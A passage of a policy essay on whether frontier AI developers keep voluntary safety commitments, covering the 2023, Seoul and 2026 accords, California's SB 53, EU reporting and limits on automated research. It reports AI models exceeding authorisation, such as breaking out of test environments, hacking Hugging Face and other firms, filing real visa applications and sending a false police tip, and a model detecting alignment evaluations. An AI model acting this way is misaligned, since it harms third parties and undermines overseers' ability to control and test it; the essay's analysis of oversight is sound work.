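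Some of the twelve norms probably need less legal enforcement than others. A developer has little to gain from a model that makes sexual images of children (Norm 7), the public would be revolted, and anyone who obtained such an image could report it. Theft of model weights (Norm 6) would harm the developer itself. Conscience and self-interest are probably least effective at upholding Norm 2, on testing, because skipping a test saves time and only the staff would know.

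### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies promised to:

1. attack their own models to find dangers, and let outsiders do so too
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments
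3. protect unreleased model weights
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. publish each major new model's abilities and limits
7. give priority to research on social risks, such as bias
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The last two commitments are so general that a company could hardly break them. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than any on the market at the time. The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

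Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explicitly said how test results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find that its model was dangerous and release it anyway without breaking its commitments.

Nine more companies signed later, the last of them Apple in July 2024. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16. They broke each commitment into specific actions, then looked for public evidence that each company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

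A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company that guards its weights well has some reason not to publish how. Companies also have their own interest in good security, so their true record is probably better than 17%. Still, a customer or journalist who wanted to reward the careful companies could not have identified them. The study doesn't show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour, since they might have done many of the same things without signing.

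### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

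The evaluator METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks by March 2025.

| Company | First framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023, as a trial version |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, days before the Seoul summit |
| Magic, Naver | Later in 2024 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia | Early 2025 |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 |

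The cluster in early 2025 is decent evidence that a public promise with a deadline gets companies to act, at least when they only have to publish a document. But eight of the 20 signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing by then. xAI gave itself three months to finish its draft and took six, and nobody penalised it or those eight companies.

Following a framework under commercial pressure is also harder than publishing one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published its first safety documentation weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Both positions were arguable because the companies had not agreed in Seoul whether releasing an experimental version to the public counted as deployment.

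### How companies rewrote their own promises

A company can rewrite a voluntary commitment it finds inconvenient instead of breaking it. The three leading American developers have all revised their commitments, sometimes weakening them and sometimes strengthening them.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and stopped treating mass persuasion as a catastrophic danger to test for, saying that its usage rules and the instructions it gives its models would handle the problem better. It also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of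 its models (versions with extra training for a particular purpose) without listing this among the changes. The new text was stricter in that it stated more clearly which safeguards had to be ready before the release of a highly capable model.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible, which OpenAI had already disbanded, never received anything near that amount.

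Google DeepMind updated its framework in February 2025 with stronger security recommendations and a plan for models that might deceive their developers. But it made some of its measures depend on what rivals did, saying that one company's safeguards would be worth much less to society if others did not adopt them. The same week, Google removed a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, arguing that democracies should lead AI development amid global competition. A stricter third version of the framework, released in September 2025, added tests for harmful manipulation and for models that might resist being shut down. It also extended safety reviews to large-scale use inside the company.

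Anthropic went furthest both in keeping its voluntary commitments and in weakening them. In its 2023 policy, it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In May 2025 it applied new protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. This is one of the best examples of a company keeping a voluntary promise at some expense. Shortly before the release, however, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against certain sophisticated insiders.

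Then in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to stop. It would now delay development only if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to report regularly on its models' risks, with outside review of some of the reports.

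Each company gave a similar reason, that a safeguard loses some or most of its value if rivals don't adopt it too. This reasoning is convenient for them, but it is also what Shavell's analysis would predict when the gain from moving first is so large. If the companies are right, it is a strong argument for a binding rule on all of them, because it comes from the people with the most to lose from regulation.

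California's law now limits this kind of rewriting a little. Since January 2026, a large developer that materially changes its framework has had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though it can still make the change. The law may also lead companies to write vaguer frameworks, because the state can fine them for breaking a clear one.

Independent graders have given AI developers mediocre or poor marks. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published grades from a panel of outside experts. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had improved slightly since the July edition. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control. Earlier that year SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated companies' risk management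 and gave none of them more than 35%. These grades measure companies against what the graders think they should do, which is a higher standard than what the companies promised. But they show that the best voluntary practice falls well short of what many specialists consider adequate.

### The September 2026 accord

The agreement that the six companies signed with Trump is formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though the White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this one.

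Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four commitments at length. Each company will:

- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
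- give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them

The clause about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems from a test environment without authorisation, and after Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

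In some ways this promise is better than the one from 2023, because outside auditors and board committees are specific, and it is easy to tell whether a company has them. But the four steps do not include protecting model weights from theft or publishing any results, both of which companies promised in 2023. In Shavell's terms, the accord strengthens guilt, because the auditors report to the board and directors who have read a bad report cannot pretend they didn't know. It does little for disapproval, because the public will not see the report.

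The accord includes no penalties. Duball notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but not the FTC, which polices companies' deceptive claims. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start".

It originally had no dates either. On 3 December the companies agreed to some dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. The task force had told them in October to report incidents promptly. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the main dates, and *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) adds detail about the controls and roadmaps.

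| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly, with roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
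| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies only "will aim" to meet these dates. The target for hiring an auditor is the end of December, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit or for putting the controls fully into practice. The task force will deal with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, five days after the first White House commitments.

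### What happened in chemicals

The chemical industry has tried something similar. In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and killed thousands of people. The public turned against the whole industry. At the end of the 1980s, its American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and detailed codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. Members had to commit to the codes, but the association had no explicit penalty for ignoring them and did not require outside checks.

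Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used records of toxic releases, weighted by toxicity, from more than 3,000 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. The industry as a whole became cleaner, but members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than outsiders, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. Dirtier companies had also been more likely to join. King and Lenox suspected that some firms used the programme's good name as cover for not doing the work.

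In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used a different method to account for which companies chose to join the programme, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside it. In a companion paper the same year, however, they found that membership cut accidents by roughly two-thirds.

Shavell's conditions suggest an explanation for this apparent contradiction. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, kills its workers and makes the news, so the company has good reasons to follow a safety code. It has less reason to control emissions, which drift over neighbours who may never know where they came from. If frontier developers behave the same way, the accord should work best against failures that embarrass the company at once, such as a model hacking a stranger's database, and worst against dangers that fall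 on other people and are hard to trace, such as a model helping someone with a pathogen.

The trade association seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since it later made outside certification compulsory for its members.

### What happened in nuclear power

The nuclear industry has the better record. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By the end of the year the companies that ran American reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves. Its inspectors, many of them borrowed from other plants, visit each site every couple of years and grade it from 1 to 5. The institute keeps the grades confidential but shows them to the industry's chief executives, so those whose plants do badly have to face peers who know it. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

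In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the end of the 1990s it had fewer than one. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules over the same period and operators gained experience.

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another accident anywhere would ruin them all. That gave each of them a reason to care how the others behaved, but it was not always enough. At Peach Bottom, a badly run plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked only after the regulator had shown that it would act. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and its owner had done little. In March 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president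 then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

Even together, the institute and the Commission missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin steel lining to hold the pressure.

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that there are only a few companies and one company's failure harms the rest. After OpenAI's system hacked Hugging Face, all the developers faced calls for regulation. But American utilities in the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies, so they could tell one another how to run a reactor safely without losing business. AI developers compete for the same customers. They also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so a company that ignores its peers has less to fear. In both respects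 the accord currently looks more like Responsible Care.

### What the accord could prove

If all six companies hire auditors by 31 December, that will be only weak evidence that developers keep norms no law enforces. Hiring auditors is easy, and the rush of frameworks before the Paris summit already showed that companies can meet such a deadline. If a company misses the date, that will be much stronger evidence of the opposite, since a company that breaks an easy promise four weeks after repeating it is unlikely to keep a harder one.

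Sceptics of new law would have real support if, during 2027, an auditor found a serious fault and the company delayed a valuable model to fix it, if other signatories pressured a laggard into complying, or if companies chose to publish their auditors' findings, including the bad ones. The case for binding law would be stronger if companies kept auditors away from unreleased models, replaced an auditor after a critical report, or weakened their minimum standards as soon as a model failed them. The worst result for self-regulation would be another break-in like the one at Hugging Face by a model whose controls an auditor had just approved.

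Counting incidents is the obvious way to judge whether developers keep voluntary norms, but it requires data that companies cannot choose to withhold. King and Lenox could compare members of the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care program with non-members only because a 1986 federal law made plants report their toxic releases whether or not they had joined. If reporting is voluntary, a fall in reported AI incidents might mean that models had become safer or that companies were reporting less. New York's reporting requirement, which begins in January 2027, should help a little, though it will cover only some incidents and a handful of companies.

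Even if the companies behave well in 2027, it would be hard to credit conscience alone. They made these promises while Congress was considering bills to license or block their models, and in the accord they raised the possibility of turning the steps into law. They may behave well partly because they expect legislation if they don't. The nuclear operators were in roughly the same position.

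## Can the duty be stated and a breach detected?

A company can obey a law only if it can work out what the law requires, and officials can enforce it only if they can tell when someone has broken it. Some good norms don't meet both conditions, and Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) is still a useful guide to why.

### Duties and aspirations

Fuller distinguished the morality of duty from the morality of aspiration. Duty sets the minimum that people owe one another, and we blame those who fall below it but do not praise those who merely comply. Aspiration concerns excellence, and we admire people who achieve it without condemning those who do not. Fuller borrowed a comparison from Adam Smith, who likened the rules of justice to the rules of grammar and those of the other virtues to critics' advice on elegant writing. A teacher can identify grammatical errors in a dull essay, but correcting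 them will not make it good.

Fuller argued that law can directly enforce only duties. A legislature can ban gambling because of the harm it does, but it cannot order people to spend their evenings on something worthier of their abilities. He also warned against setting duties too high, since compulsion can stifle experiment.

Most of the twelve norms contain some of each.

| Norm | What a law could state as a duty | What remains an aspiration |
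|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapons | Keep safeguards that pass a set test | Never help a killer |
| 2. Testing | Run named tests before use or release | Find every dangerous ability |
| 3. Safety framework | Publish one and follow it | Promise enough |
| 4. Incidents | Report listed events by a deadline | Be candid |
| 5. Whistleblowers | Do not punish staff who report dangers | Run a company where people speak freely |
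| 6. Model weights | Use listed security controls | Keep out the best-funded spies |
| 7. Sexual images | Block them with adequate safeguards | Very little |
| 8. Manipulation | Avoid listed tactics, such as guilt at a goodbye | Treat users with respect |
| 9. Disclosure | Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Keep the public well informed |
| 10. Pace of AI research | Stay within a measured limit, if anyone can define one | Leave people time to understand the results |
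| 11. Cruelty to models | Avoid listed practices, if anyone knows which ones hurt | Treat models kindly |
| 12. Sharing the gains | Pay a tax | Share fairly |

The enforceable part of a norm is not always the important part, since a company can publish a weak framework and follow it exactly. Norm 12 has a different problem, because it would require each developer to share its gains fairly. Fuller argued that agencies do badly when they distribute economic goods by ruling on individual claims, as American agencies then did with television channels and airline routes. Congress can define a tax exactly, however, and a tax would therefore be easier to run than such a duty.

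Fuller set out eight conditions for workable law, including that rules be public, stable and possible to obey. He illustrated them with a story about a king called Rex, who breaks each one in turn. Rex starts by deciding disputes case by case, without general rules, and ends by drafting a good code that his judgments ignore. H. L. A. Hart objected that a wicked government could satisfy all eight conditions, just as a skilled poisoner follows the principles of poisoning. Hart was right that the conditions do not make a law good, but a law that fails them badly will not work, however good its purpose.

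### Principles or rules

Legislators can write a norm into law as a broad principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", or as a specific rule, such as a test that every developer must run in a set way. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is an early discussion of this choice for frontier AI. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which conduct would achieve its aims, but they are vaguer and cost more to enforce.

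Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. Their stated assumptions included that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They wrote that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules.

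The assumptions still look right for testing, since a protocol from 2024 would miss much of what current models can do. Any duty based on testing is also weaker when models can recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

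The arguments for starting with broad principles look weaker for incident reporting. Reporting an incident to a regulator requires no new technique, and developers have a reason to read a vague duty narrowly. Schuett and colleagues accepted that some requirements could be rules from the start, and incident reporting should be one of them.

Fuller thought a vague standard could be clear enough if it drew on a practice people already understood. A court can decide what "reasonable care" means for a surgeon because thousands of other surgeons do the same operation. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their practices change every few months, so "reasonable care" gives a developer much less guidance.

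### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California tried a version of each approach. In August 2024 its legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the following month. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Written safety protocol, cybersecurity, and the ability to shut the model down completely | No specific safeguards |
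| Main duty | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of "critical harm", and withhold a model that poses one | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audit | Yearly, from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

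SB 1047 reserved those penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum penalty would have been $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for the next.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. These objections do not explain why he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models above a computing threshold. The better explanation is that SB 53 requires less of developers.

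SB 53 is also easier to obey. A developer mostly has to do what it said it would do, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to predict whether a court would later call a risk unreasonable. But SB 1047's broader terms would have covered more of what has happened since. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

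### Complaints under the state laws

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 concerned how a company interpreted its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cyber capability. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not.

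OpenAI may have been telling the truth about what it meant. But if a company can write a rule, break it on one reading and then explain which reading it intended, it can choose the reading under which it complied. Courts often read an ambiguous contract clause against the party that drafted it. A legislature could apply the same principle to safety frameworks, which would also discourage companies from writing vague ones.

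Incident reporting is another weak point. California officials said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The state's definition of a reportable incident generally requires a death or injury, so it leaves out most break-ins. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition from January, and that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

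Even when an incident qualifies for reporting under SB 53, the developer has to give officials only the date, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. The law does not authorise the state's emergency office to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

Newsom has since ordered officials to recommend a wider definition. LawAI, a research group, proposes making four kinds of event reportable whether or not harm results: unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and damage to critical infrastructure. This is a good list because an engineer can see that each has happened. Under the current wording, a developer whose model deceives it must judge whether the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and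 two honest people could disagree about that.

LawAI would also apply the duty to the developer instead of the model. Public data do not show whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach used enough computing power to count as a frontier model under SB 53. Another proposal would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, since a duty to report only known incidents gives them a reason not to look for others.

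### An order without a statute

In October 2026 the White House tried to make incident reporting mandatory by announcing it. Anthropic had disclosed that a model in testing filed 20 visa applications on a live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications. Police in Philadelphia also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

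The leaders of Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this process "is not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published their statement in full.

The statement cites no statute. It refers to the president's decision to create the task force, the companies' September accord, and the government's responsibility to protect its systems, none of which obviously creates a legal duty. A president can direct federal agencies but needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to command private companies, as the Supreme Court held in 1952 when it stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills. The accord has no penalties, and Curi and colleagues note that the task force did not explain what would happen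 to a company that failed to report. No federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta.

The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

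Four months earlier, in June, the government had used real legal power to force the same company, Anthropic, to withdraw models. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which carries criminal penalties, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. A company that remembers June may well obey the October order too, but out of fear of what officials might do next. That is close to Rex's first method of governing, in which there is no rule that anyone can look up.

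The order also leaves basic terms undefined. Almost any mistake by a chatbot is an "incident" involving a model. Anthropic discovered the visa applications in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October. If the time for disclosure is counted from discovery, it is unclear whether a delay of up to two weeks is immediate. A rule that listed the events to be disclosed and set a deadline running from discovery would remove this uncertainty.

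Fischer and Presta describe two other cases that show why a deadline is necessary. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked.

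### Does the EU's law reach the laboratory?

The European Union has a statute with penalties, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents. In October the EU's AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The questions cover security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), outside evaluation, and the monitoring of use (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January, though the Commission says it is still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

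One dispute is about what the companies had to report. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", but legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) explains that only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face breach, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice that OpenAI signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

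The other dispute is about tests before release. The Act exempts research and, broadly, covers a model only once its developer has put it on the EU market. OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Herbosch argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a report on it then had to include the internal model too. People who spoke to Bloomberg said officials might also treat the breakouts as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

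If the Commission fines a company on such a reading, the company will complain that it had no fair notice. The complaint would have some force over internal testing, where the text is unclear, but less over cyberattacks, because the Commission had published its interpretation and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. An unclear duty leads to this kind of uneven reporting.

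The Act might not cover an incident that involved only unreleased models. The EU could close that gap by requiring developers to report whenever one of their models, released or not, acts on computers in the EU. That would be easier to check than whether a model was "on the market", because the victim of a break-in often knows about it.

### Turning a limit on pace into a duty

Norm 10 is the hardest of the twelve to state as a duty. Under it, developers should limit the pace of automated AI research so that people can keep checking the results. A statute would have to define automated AI research, choose a quantity to limit, set the limit, and give inspectors a way to measure that quantity.

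The simplest proposal is a ban, such as the bill Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September 2026 to prohibit artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). A ban must define what it forbids. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a pause on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, would cover a coding agent that speeds up a training program, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Covering both would stop ordinary work at every lab, but if the definition covered only research without any human involvement, a company could comply by adding a token human approval.

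The SAFE AI Act, the bipartisan House bill, takes a more flexible approach. Its central provision, as quoted by Hashim and colleagues, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, and they call the bill the first to tackle the problem directly.

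Leaving the details to an agency is sensible, since any number Congress chose would soon be wrong, but it also postpones the difficulty of defining the duty. The Institute for Security and Technology observed in June that there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement. It cited a discouraging precedent, a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

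The bounds could apply to three things, of which computing power is the easiest to count. But a fixed limit on computing power loosens as methods improve. If researchers find ways to get the same result with a third of the computing each year, the same limit allows nine times as much effective computing after two years. Companies can also get around the limit by relabeling a research experiment as product testing.

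Human oversight is closer to the purpose of the norm. Suppose AI agents at a lab make 10,000 changes to its research code each day, and 50 engineers each spend eight hours a day reviewing them, at 20 minutes per change. They can review 1,200, or 12%. If they choose changes at random and 1% of the changes contain the same recognisable fault, they will almost certainly find it. If only one change is dangerous, they have a 12% chance of looking at it. An inspector could verify the 12% from the company's logs, but not whether the engineers understood what they read.

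That leaves capability itself, and a dispute over how to measure it began within days of the first serious proposal. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

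Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. The tester shows the model a passage one piece at a time and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each piece that came next. The prediction loss is the average of −ln p over the passage, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 1/4 has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. If that probability rises to 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2.

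This has advantages as a legal measure. It is a single number that takes little computation to calculate, and it changes smoothly during training, so a developer can see a limit approaching. By contrast, a developer may not learn that a model can design a virus until someone thinks to test for it.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate. But he objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

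The last objection seems the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would still allow such gains, and companies would pursue them, much as British householders bricked up windows when the government taxed houses by the number they had. The test would also be unusually easy to game, because a company under a limit wants a bad score. It could train its model to predict the test passage poorly and lose little of value. Examiners could reduce this by keeping the passage secret and changing it often.

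Kaplan's objections count against using perplexity as the only limit, but they are weaker against using it as a warning sign alongside tests of research and hacking skill. If an unusual jump on any of these measures triggered an inspection, a company would have to hold back on all of them at once to avoid one.

The Altman-Brockman plan is also only a proposed agreement among companies. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, even if their motives are good. A statute would remove that risk and bind the labs that declined to join.

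A delay is much easier to verify than a capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

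Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in their reply to Amodei's essay, used a model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Nobody will be able to check this estimate, but it is plausible, since researchers can keep improving their methods while the big training run waits, and rivals do not stop. Legislators should therefore not assume that a six-week pause would delay dangerous capabilities by six weeks.

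The 14-day wait is the better candidate for a legal duty, though its effect may also be small. If a lab finishes a new model every 90 days and uses it to help build the next, the wait would lengthen that cycle by at most about 16%, and by less in practice, because the lab can keep using the previous model. The wait would be most useful if examiners spent it testing the new model.

Putting the workable parts together, a law on the pace of automated research could require each frontier developer to:

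- wait a fixed number of days after finishing a model before using it for AI research, and give examiners access during that time
- have people review a random share of the research code that AI writes, and keep the logs
- stop using a model for research if it improves by more than a set amount on any of several measures, until examiners have checked its safeguards

Developers can always obey the last item, a duty to stop using a model once measurements show it is too capable. They cannot fully predict what a training run will produce, so a law that punished them for building such a model could demand the impossible, which Fuller argued laws should not do.

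Keeping the rule stable would be harder, because regulators would need to change the amounts often. Companies plan training runs months ahead, so the law should fix how much notice a change requires. Detecting a breach would be harder still. The victim of a break-in may notice it, but nobody outside a lab can see which model wrote its training code or when staff began using that model. Inspectors would need to work inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, or rely on whistleblowers.

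## Is liability after harm enough?

Putting inspectors inside AI companies is expensive and intrusive. A government could instead wait until a model injures somebody and then make the developer pay. Supporters of the harm test like this approach because the state acts only when there is a victim. Supporters of the risk test reply that some injuries are too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. Both sides want developers to take care, but they disagree about whether the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make them do so.

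### What decides between liability and regulation

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability with safety regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

A company usually knows more than officials do about its own product. Liability uses that knowledge by leaving the company to look for the cheapest precaution that works, whereas a regulator may require the wrong one. Regulation has the advantage when officials know more, as with the secret details of nuclear weapons, or when research on a danger costs more than any one company would spend.

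A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. Shavell calls this the "judgment-proof problem" in a later survey of liability law. Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Since the mid-1990s, the trust that took over its debts has paid victims ten cents on the dollar or less.

Liability also deters a company too little if its victims are unlikely to sue. They may not know what hurt them, or each may have lost too little to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile.

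Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to check every company, including the careful ones.

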